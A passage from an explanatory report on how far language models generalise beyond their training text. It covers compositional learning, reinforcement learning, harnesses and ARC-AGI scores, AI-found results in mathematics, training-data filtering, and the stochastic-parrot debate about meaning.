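The two theories also differ in that Zhao and colleagues compare whole problems with the training data, while Liang and colleagues compare single steps, which can be familiar even when their combination is new. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss on new problems is at most the training loss plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. By that measure, a test made up entirely of new combinations is as different from training as possible, so the bound allows any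 loss and doesn't predict failure. Both sets of experiments suggest that a model can carry steps over to new combinations if its training has shown that the steps are separate.

### When nothing licenses a substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define a limit on what a model can learn by treating fragments as interchangeable. Suppose a hidden rule turns three words into one, and the training data contains these examples:

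- dax wug ner → fep
- mip tol ner → fep
- dax wug blick → norp

"Dax wug" and "mip tol" had the same effect before "ner". A model that treats them as interchangeable can predict that "mip tol blick" gives "norp", although it has never seen that input. Without the second example, nothing in the data would connect the two pairs, and the hidden rule could give any word for "mip tol blick".

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least k settings in the training data and produce the same result in every setting they share. The data's coverage is the set of inputs that a model can reach from its training examples by swapping equivalent fragments. Anyone with the data can calculate the coverage before training, whatever kind of network they plan to use.

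To test this, the researchers generated hidden rules at random, so that only substitution could help. They trained a small GPT-2 network on 10,000 examples with a vocabulary of 50 words. Its accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at about 2 per cent, the same as guessing, however long they trained it. Inside the coverage, it learned fastest where many shared settings showed that two fragments were equivalent, and a single shared setting was often not enough in practice.

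This way of learning takes a lot of data. For a vocabulary of n words and a hidden rule with two stages, Chang and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where k is the number of shared settings a learner needs. For two shared settings the exponent is 2.25, and they measured 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary requires nearly five times as many examples. Larger models needed just as many examples, across sizes from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. For rules with three stages, writing out the steps reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

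Written steps did not fully solve the problem when one piece of information affected the answer in two ways. Suppose the date the customer bought the plant pot determines both whether the guarantee is still valid and which version of the shop's terms applies. Two customers may both have a valid guarantee but be subject to different terms, so a model can't treat the two cases as interchangeable. In the experiments, networks formed a separate internal representation for each value of the shared information instead of a general one. After 36,000 passes over nearly all possible combinations, one network reached 96 per cent accuracy but still had no general representation.

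Real language gives a model more ways to generalise than random rules do. Chang and colleagues mention two besides substitution. A model can use a property of an operation, such as the fact that 31 + 46 equals 46 + 31, or it can reuse one operation at different points in a chain. Reuse would explain much of the success with Greek letters, since "reverse" does the same thing at step two as at step nine. An induction head can also copy a word it has never seen in that position. The coverage limit is strict only for a learner that relies on substitution alone. It is most relevant to arbitrary facts and conventions, which a model can't work out from a general rule.

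### Does reinforcement learning create new combinations?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new combinations of steps or makes them more likely to use combinations they already had.

Sceptics point out that reinforcement learning raises the chance that a model's first answer is right, but that the original model often catches up if it gets enough attempts at the same question. *From f x and g x to f g x*, a post by researchers who reject the sceptical view, describes this shrinking gap as a main reason people hold it. Fu and Liu also found that reinforcement learning mostly improved the first answer and made little difference when models could give many answers, although it raised their Llama model's score on the long SCAN sequences from 12 to 23 per cent.

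*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) supports part of the sceptical view with a controlled experiment. It used arithmetic with scrambled number names, so that a small model could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers trained copies of the model on problems with two to five steps, showing each copy one method or both. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

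The copy that had learned both methods at first used them at random. It soon learned which to use for which problem, and its accuracy on the longer problems rose from 47 to 96 per cent. The copies that had learned only one method did not develop the other. The forward-only copy barely improved, from 57 to 58 per cent, while the backward-only copy rose from 25 to 51 per cent by learning to solve the problems that suited its method.

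Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested the model on problems made of several parts, where each answer fed into the next part. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at problems with three to five parts if it had already seen two-part examples, but made no difference if it had seen only the separate parts.

Other results favour the opposite conclusion. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones in a string-transformation task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their own findings are in tension with this. For *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, researchers used an artificial system of symbols, so they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained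 model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Training the model on its own successful answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

Part of the dispute may be about what counts as new. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so nobody would say it could solve it. If training raises its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, it solves the problem 82 per cent of the time. The model could already produce every step, and training only made the right ones more likely, but the original model would almost never have produced the full solution.

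The same arithmetic may explain why a few examples of composition can matter so much. If training rewards only correct final answers and the model never solves a composed problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. He and colleagues tested this with tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Reinforcement learning on single operations made models better at those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them. Training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest when a calculation split into branches and later combined their results. As these problems grew, the accuracy of models trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero, and even models trained on complete problems declined sharply.

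*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea by joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on two-part problems also improved results on three-part ones. How far such training transfers seems to depend on a problem's structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse structure with length. For example, a model may be able to repeat one operation 50 times but still fail to combine three different ones.

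### Splitting a problem outside the model

The software around a model, called a harness, can do some of the combining of learned steps. It determines what input the model gets, what information it keeps and what actions it can take during a task. A simple harness adds every action and result to one growing prompt, so after a few hundred steps the prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training.

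Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses that avoid this by dividing the work. In their preferred design, the full text stays in a file, and the main model writes a program that cuts it into pieces, sends each piece to a separate model call with a fresh prompt, and combines the answers. Each call receives a short and familiar kind of input, even if the task as a whole is new.

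Suppose the shop wants to know how many of its 10,000 complaint letters ask for a refund. A model that can classify one letter can classify them all this way, and the program counts the results. Errors also do less damage here than in a chain of dependent steps. If the model misreads 1 per cent of the letters, the total is off by at most 100, whereas a 10,000-step calculation with the same error rate would almost certainly fail.

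Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on versions between 2 and 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, they trained it to find two items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens and tested it on finding eight in texts of up to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster, but its gains carried over less to the long ones. With the dividing harness, its scores on the long tasks rose almost in step with its scores on the short ones. The strategy also carried over between subjects. For example, training the model to sort questions by type helped it identify spam.

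A harness that could run code but not call other models did well on tasks that a program could solve, such as following links in a graph. It struggled when each piece of text needed a model to read it. The dividing harness depends on its model calls reading each piece correctly. Where Zhang and colleagues could check these calls, accuracy was about the same on the long tasks as on the short ones.

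Splitting a text can also separate parts that need to be read together. If a customer requests a refund on Monday and later writes "as I said on Tuesday, please forget the refund", a call given only Monday's letter will still count a refund request. The main model can avoid this by grouping the letters by customer before dividing them, but only if it detects that the grouping matters.

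## Tests on tasks unlike the training text

Longer chains still consist of familiar steps. Some researchers have gone further and built tasks whose rules contradict the training texts, so a model that gives the usual answer gets the task wrong.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 38 + 47 is 85. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 86, because 8 + 7 makes one nine with six left over, and 3 + 4 plus the carried 1 makes 8. The method is otherwise the same, but nearly every sum in the training texts is in base 10. A test has to use sums that carry in base 9, since others, such as 31 + 46, have the same answer in both bases. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues included base-9 addition in a set of 11 altered tasks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, made few mistakes with two-digit sums in base 10 and many more in base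 9. Across the set, models usually had some success under the altered rules but did much worse than under the normal ones.

The same year, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The code determines the answer, so it shouldn't matter how likely the message is as a piece of English. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely messages and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones.

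In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took school word problems, changed the names and numbers, and in some cases added a true but irrelevant remark. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, although o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, lost less than most.

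In the first two studies, the models could partly apply a rule but were drawn towards common answers. The kiwi result is less clear-cut, because schoolbook problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and a pupil who expects every number to matter might also subtract the five small kiwis. Developers have since replaced all these models several times, so the scores are out of date, but later tests still used problems where the usual answer is wrong.

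### Invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues applied this idea to whole languages. In each prompt, they use ordinary English to describe a fictional language with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and where possible they ask for about 20 sentences. The prompts contain no sample output, so a model has no example to copy or extend.

A simple rule of this type, made up for this report, is that every sentence must end by repeating its first word. "The pot stopped working" becomes "The pot stopped working the". English sentences almost never end in "the", so everything a model has learned about which words follow which makes the right answer unlikely, and only the meaning of the instruction favours it.

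The study uses three types of rules. The first tests whether a model can distinguish words that are only mentioned in the prompt from words it is supposed to use. The second requires the model to ignore relationships of meaning that it would normally follow. The third is a kind of translation, in which the model must preserve the relations within a text while radically changing its surface. The translation tasks have answer keys, so an output can be exactly right.

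The researchers tested five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen with written reasoning switched on, Qwen with it switched off, OLMo, and a base Llama model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained to follow instructions. Each set-up produced 50 separate outputs per rule, for a total of 250 per rule. For every rule but one, the researchers rotated three wordings of the prompt, since small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answer. They accepted weaker performance than other available models offered so that they could include some models close to pure next-token predictors, because success by such a model is better evidence about what next-token prediction can teach.

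Every rule was clearly followed by at least one set-up, and most rules by most set-ups. A few translations matched the answer key exactly, although one of the two translation rules was much harder than the other. Llama's outputs shifted less than the other models' outputs.

Zimmerman and colleagues call this an existence proof. The strong form of the stochastic-parrot claim covers everything language models do, so a few clear cases that superficial word patterns can't explain are enough to refute it, however often the models fail elsewhere. An existence proof doesn't show how common such cases are or what representation the model used. The researchers also say that their results are not evidence of human-like understanding, and that the five set-ups differ in too many ways to show which features of a model help. A critic could make the weaker claim that the models rely on more abstract patterns,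 but Zimmerman and colleagues would agree with that.

Familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the outputs. The researchers suggest that the models may often have the relevant knowledge but poor control over whether the instruction or the usual wording determines the next token. Opiełka and colleagues' antonym experiment supports this, since their models could represent a relation that had little effect on the answer.

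### Puzzles with unstated rules

In the invented-language study, the prompt includes the rule, but in the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised, the test-taker has to work it out. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid.

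ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models scored 0 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020 and 5 per cent in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent that December. On the harder second version, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second.

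Because the puzzle format was already known, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing any of the hidden ones. This could produce what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, so a middling score evidently doesn't require a large language model.

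ARC Prize changed the format in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small, hand-designed video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorise them. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. At launch, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51 per cent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues.

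ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of games played by the two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one button turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.

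The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Breakout. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. After making such a mistake, a model wasted actions testing moves from the other game. The models made the wrong abstraction in these cases, treating two games as alike because they looked similar and ignoring differences in how they worked.

Success could also mislead a model. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept using that theory and never recovered.

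ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression. Opus 4.7 quickly reduced its observations to a short theory, often a false one. GPT-5.5 was more likely to produce the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

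In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games, although the GPT-5.6 family had reached 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. It would be strange if a model with these results couldn't learn a simple video game.

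OpenAI found that the harness explained much of the result. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began discarding the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised the record when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it generated a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. The company has an interest in a higher score, but the weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point gain can't reflect a difference in what the model had learned from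 its training texts.

In the replays, GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. This may show an inability to settle on an abstraction, but a player that forgot its reasoning after every move would behave in roughly the same way. We can only guess how much the harness contributed, and the harness wouldn't explain why the models brought up Breakout in the first place.

A harness can also help the model. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. They report scores of 99 per cent on the public games with Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a different model or setting and kept the better result. But the harness contained no rules for particular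 games, so the models still had to discover them.

Chollet's view, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is that general settings available to every customer are fair, while a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these percentages for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, at different settings for how much it reasons before acting:

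| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores news reports often compare, 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from different harnesses. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both, with 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, so the harness accounts for only part of the improvement.

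The adapter gave Astra memory, but Astra had to do the abstraction itself. It summarised a game in a few lines of shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan listed which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it first wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat that run as a comparison with people.

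In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in ARC Prize's table. Faisal reports from the December results that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this score with the adapter, but scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower in the table, at 97.72 per cent, but higher with the Standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. Which model looks better at learning new games therefore depends on whether the test requires the model to decide what to write down.

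The ARC Prize competition required entries to run offline on limited hardware. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. They saved useful scripts, along with the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had rejected, in files that remained available after the prompt had filled up.

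No part of that system was trained on the test games. The model's weights contained a general ability to form and test guesses, and the rules of each game existed only in the prompt and the files. One of the selected entries, however, used weights already adjusted by reinforcement learning, so games of this kind may not have been entirely new to it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Companies' secrecy about their training data matters much less when a model is tested on an open problem in mathematics. If nobody had found the answer, no training text contained it.

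One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a type of problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each mentioning up to three variables, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. The best earlier algorithms took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which is about half a trillion for 100 variables.

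That is an enormous saving, but the exponent still grows in proportion to n, since 1.31ⁿ is about 2^(0.39n). The hypothesis was that no algorithm could escape this. In the exact form given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), there is some constant c greater than zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

2^(cn) × (a polynomial in the length of the formula)

Refuting this requires algorithms that achieve this running time for every c, however small, so refuting it for c = 0.39 or c = 0.1 isn't enough.

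In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that an AI model had found. OpenAI's came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm with no human input. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the running time is

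2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Here O means "at most a constant times". The exponent is n times the fraction log log n / √log n, which approaches zero as n grows. The fraction eventually falls below any given c, so this one algorithm works for every c.

The fraction falls very slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables and still 0.19 for 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. This is because each level of the algorithm's calculation squares the size of the network it can handle and reduces the exponent for each part by a constant factor. Repeated squaring goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, so even a very large problem needs only a few levels and gets only a few of these reductions.

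The same paper estimates that algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the refutation shows what is possible in principle but won't help anyone solve a real scheduling problem.

The result also leaves some related questions open. It carries over to problems that researchers can translate into 3-SAT without adding many variables, such as vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The translation is harder if the chosen points must also be connected to each other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that a natural way to express connection uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the formula gives an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is larger than n, so the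 saving disappears.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes that researchers fall back on a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. Under a version for 3-SAT, no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is consistent with this conjecture because, for large enough n, dividing n by √log n reduces it less than raising it to the power c does. The paper on crossover points observes that either refutation also disproves a hypothesis about a related problem, Sparse Max-3-SAT, which neither original paper had mentioned.

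As with base-9 addition, the familiar answer was wrong. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis, so a model trained on the literature would have learned about it mainly from text that treated it as true. A model that could only continue the usual pattern would have kept assuming it.

There have been other cases. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Faisal also mentions. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

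These results show that models can reach conclusions that no one has already written down. It is harder to say how new the individual steps were. A proof may combine methods that are all in the literature, as the letter about the plant pot combines an old opening with a familiar calculation. Most human proofs do that too, and finding the right combination is often the hard part.

Published successes are weak evidence of reliability, because failed attempts usually go unpublished. A proof checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures, as with retries on a long calculation. A model that succeeds so rarely would be nearly useless to someone who could ask only once and couldn't check the answer.

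### A training method that models failed to find

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method for AI models that was as good as one human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the researchers' method, and neither invented one as good.

GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so a model that can produce new mathematics may still be unable to produce new training methods. Part of the reason may be that mathematical ideas are easier to test. A model can test a step in a proof by reasoning about it, and a proof checker can test a complete formal proof with little compute. A new training method may need an expensive experiment, which can give an unclear result, and a budget that covers thousands of attempts at a proof may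 cover only a handful of training runs.

The test was also hard, because Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had succeeded, and most human researchers would probably not have matched it either. The test covered only one method and two models, so it is better evidence of a gap in 2026 than of a permanent limit.

### Goals that a test can check

An ARC game detects when the player completes a level, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Epoch AI could measure how much a training method improved a model. In each case, people had decided what would count as success before the model began, even if the model had to discover the goal.

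Besides producing a score, a check of this kind identifies which attempts to reinforce during reinforcement learning and which to discard during a long search. Models may therefore have advanced fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test, which would make test scores a poor guide to how they do on other tasks. But Epoch AI's experiment shows that a clear measure isn't always enough.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones, according to Faisal. The benchmark will still need a way to score the answers.

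The letter about the plant pot has no such check. A program can confirm that the shop owes £50, but not that the customer, who likes the shop, would want to ask for all of it, or that "I was disappointed" is friendly enough. Two people who know the customer well might choose different letters for good reasons. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game may also be good at these judgements, but we can't tell that from its score on the game.

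## What a text loses when it becomes training data

People who know the customer can judge the letter about the plant pot partly because they know things the request leaves out, such as how long the customer has shopped there. The people who wrote and received the old complaint letters had similar knowledge. Once developers turn those letters into training data, a model has only the words that remain and whatever it can infer from them.

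### From a web page to a training sequence

Suppose Mrs Smith posted her complaint about the kettle on a consumer forum in 2019. The page shows the date, her username and a photograph of the scorched plug. She has crossed out one angry sentence, and the shop has replied underneath that her refund is on its way.

Many developers get such pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores each page's code with its address and the date of the visit. Software then extracts the main text and discards menus, advertisements, images and most formatting. This removes the photograph and the strikethrough on the angry sentence. The sentence may remain, so the training text may contain an accusation that Mrs Smith withdrew. The software may also remove the shop's reply, depending on how the developers have set it to treat comments.

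Filters then remove some of the text. For C4, a collection that Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google described in 2019, a program kept only lines that ended in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. That rule deletes the date, "Dear Sir or Madam," and the signature from a letter. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues left the rule out of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 2024, because it removed too much text. Other filters are meant to select for quality. For DCLM, also from 2024, Jeffrey Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text that resembled good answers to instructions or popular posts from a forum for simple explanations, and kept the top-scoring tenth. A rambling complaint might well score too low to be kept, so filtering also changes which situations a model learns about.

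Developers then remove near-duplicates. FineWeb's software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If two pages match on all eight fingerprints in any group, it treats them as duplicates. For pages that have a proportion s of their runs in common, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

That is 77 per cent when s is 0.75 and about 5 per cent when s is 0.5. If Mrs Smith posted her letter on six forums, probably only one copy remains, and the training data doesn't show that she posted it repeatedly. Developers have a good reason to remove duplicates, since repeated texts are the ones that models most often copy word for word.

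Tokenisation usually loses nothing more, because software can turn the tokens back into the same text. Developers then join the tokens of many documents, normally with a marker between documents, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. Mrs Smith's letter may end up between a recipe and a football report, or be split so that its last paragraph is in a different sequence. Developers also decide how often to draw on each source, so the proportions in the training data may not match how often people write complaints or recipes.

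| | What usually goes | What may stay in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | photographs, columns, crossings-out | "as the photo below shows" |
| Edition | which version of the text this is | "updated to add the shop's address" |
| Date | the date stored with the page | "since the shop reopened after lockdown" |
| Author | name, age, other writings | dialect, spelling, "as a retired electrician" |
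| Audience | who received the text | "your Leeds branch" |
| Replies | answers and later corrections | "thanks to everyone who replied" |

Developers choose some of these losses. FineWeb includes each page's address and date, but developers normally train only on the text. Information that nobody recorded is harder to restore. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warn of "documentation debt", where a collection is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommend collecting only as much text as developers can afford to document.

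*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) lists what the documentation for a text collection should cover, including who the speakers were, which dialect they used and in what situation they spoke or wrote. This information would help researchers choose a suitable collection, but it would help the model only if developers also put it into the training text.

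### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the purposes people use the expressions for. Even a perfect record of a text's wording would lack meaning in this sense. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A listener does this by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, with knowledge of the situation and the speaker. For example, anyone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China.

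A speaker's intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict text is given expressions without intents, so its data contains too little information to learn the relation between them, even if more text of the same kind is added.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how the second islander will reply to the first. One day it cuts the cable and takes the second islander's place in the conversation.

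The octopus handles small talk well. Then the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has seen "Cool idea, great job!" follow similar messages, and the islander may accept that as a sensible reply. Later, a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails here because a useful answer depends on what sticks and bears are like. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with this emergency, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

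Later models have weakened the practical part of the argument. Bender and Koller reason that people always have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a model that has learned rules doesn't need a stored reply for each message. The models that followed instructions for invented languages, or worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, had no stored answers to use. The octopus has also read only two people's chat, whereas a language model's training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks.

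Bender and Koller also limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data that records how pieces of text relate in meaning. Most current models have had other kinds of training too, so the argument doesn't apply to them in its original form.

Even plain text can contain partial links to something beyond it. Bender and Koller's example is computer code, which often includes tests stating what a program should return for a given input. They think developers would have to equip a model to recognise these tests. But training the model to predict text may be enough. If a test states that adding 2 and 3 should return 5, a model that can do the sum will predict the "5" better than one that can't.

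The remaining claim is about what understanding is. If understanding is grasping what a speaker wants in a shared world, then useful replies are evidence of it but don't amount to it. Bender and Koller say that models learn "some reflection of meaning", which they regard as very useful.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system that combines word sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning". They explain that its text still seems meaningful because readers always build a partial picture of the writer, even of a stranger, and use it to interpret the words. Readers do the same with a model's output, imagining a writer who doesn't exist.

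Much of the evidence about abstract rules counts against the idea that models haphazardly stitch together familiar sequences, but the point about readers is harder to dismiss. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave GPT-3 a question from a Covid survey, which asked whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A reader could not tell from the wording that nobody had had those thoughts.

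### Co-text and context

The objection becomes more precise with Durt's distinction between co-text (the other words around a word or passage) and context (the whole situation in which people use it). "This is a very insightful paper" can be sincere praise or sarcasm, depending on who wrote it, about what, and in what mood.

According to Durt, people can learn from co-text only because they already understand a good deal of context. Being told that the shehnai is like an Indian oboe teaches you something only if you know what some of those words refer to. A small child can often learn the word "cat" from a single example, because cats are already part of the child's world. A model has no such starting point, and Durt argues that adding cameras and motors wouldn't provide one, because the model would only receive more data to relate to other data.

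That last step may apply to brains as well, since a brain also receives signals and relates them to other signals. Durt therefore needs a further reason why a child's eyes provide context and a robot's camera doesn't. The reason could be the shared life Durt appeals to, in which things matter to people before they have words for them. But the argument would then be about living among people and would have little to do with missing camera data.

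Durt's concession that models compensate remarkably well for missing context follows from the same account. People produced the training texts while doing things in the world, so the patterns in the texts carry traces of those activities. Durt and colleagues describe models as capturing the "statistical contours" of how people use language. They object that Bender and Koller separate form from meaning so sharply that they leave unexplained how recombining forms can produce new text that makes sense. They add that the contours are partial and distorted. Writing captures only some of what people do with language, and most languages have no written form.

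*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It describes generative models as "context machines", whose basic task is to determine what should come next given the current context. It also compares attention to the hermeneutic circle, an idea from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, in which a reader uses each part of a text to understand the whole and the whole to understand each part. In a transformer, the vector for each token similarly changes as it takes in information from other tokens.

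On this account, a model faces the same three problems as a human interpreter: meaning depends on the situation, several readings can be valid at once, and readings can conflict. Kommers and colleagues conclude that models do interpret, though not as people do, and that interpretation also happens in the exchange between a model and its user. In their view, a model's output offers one particular perspective even when it seems to have none, and the model should make clear which perspective that is.

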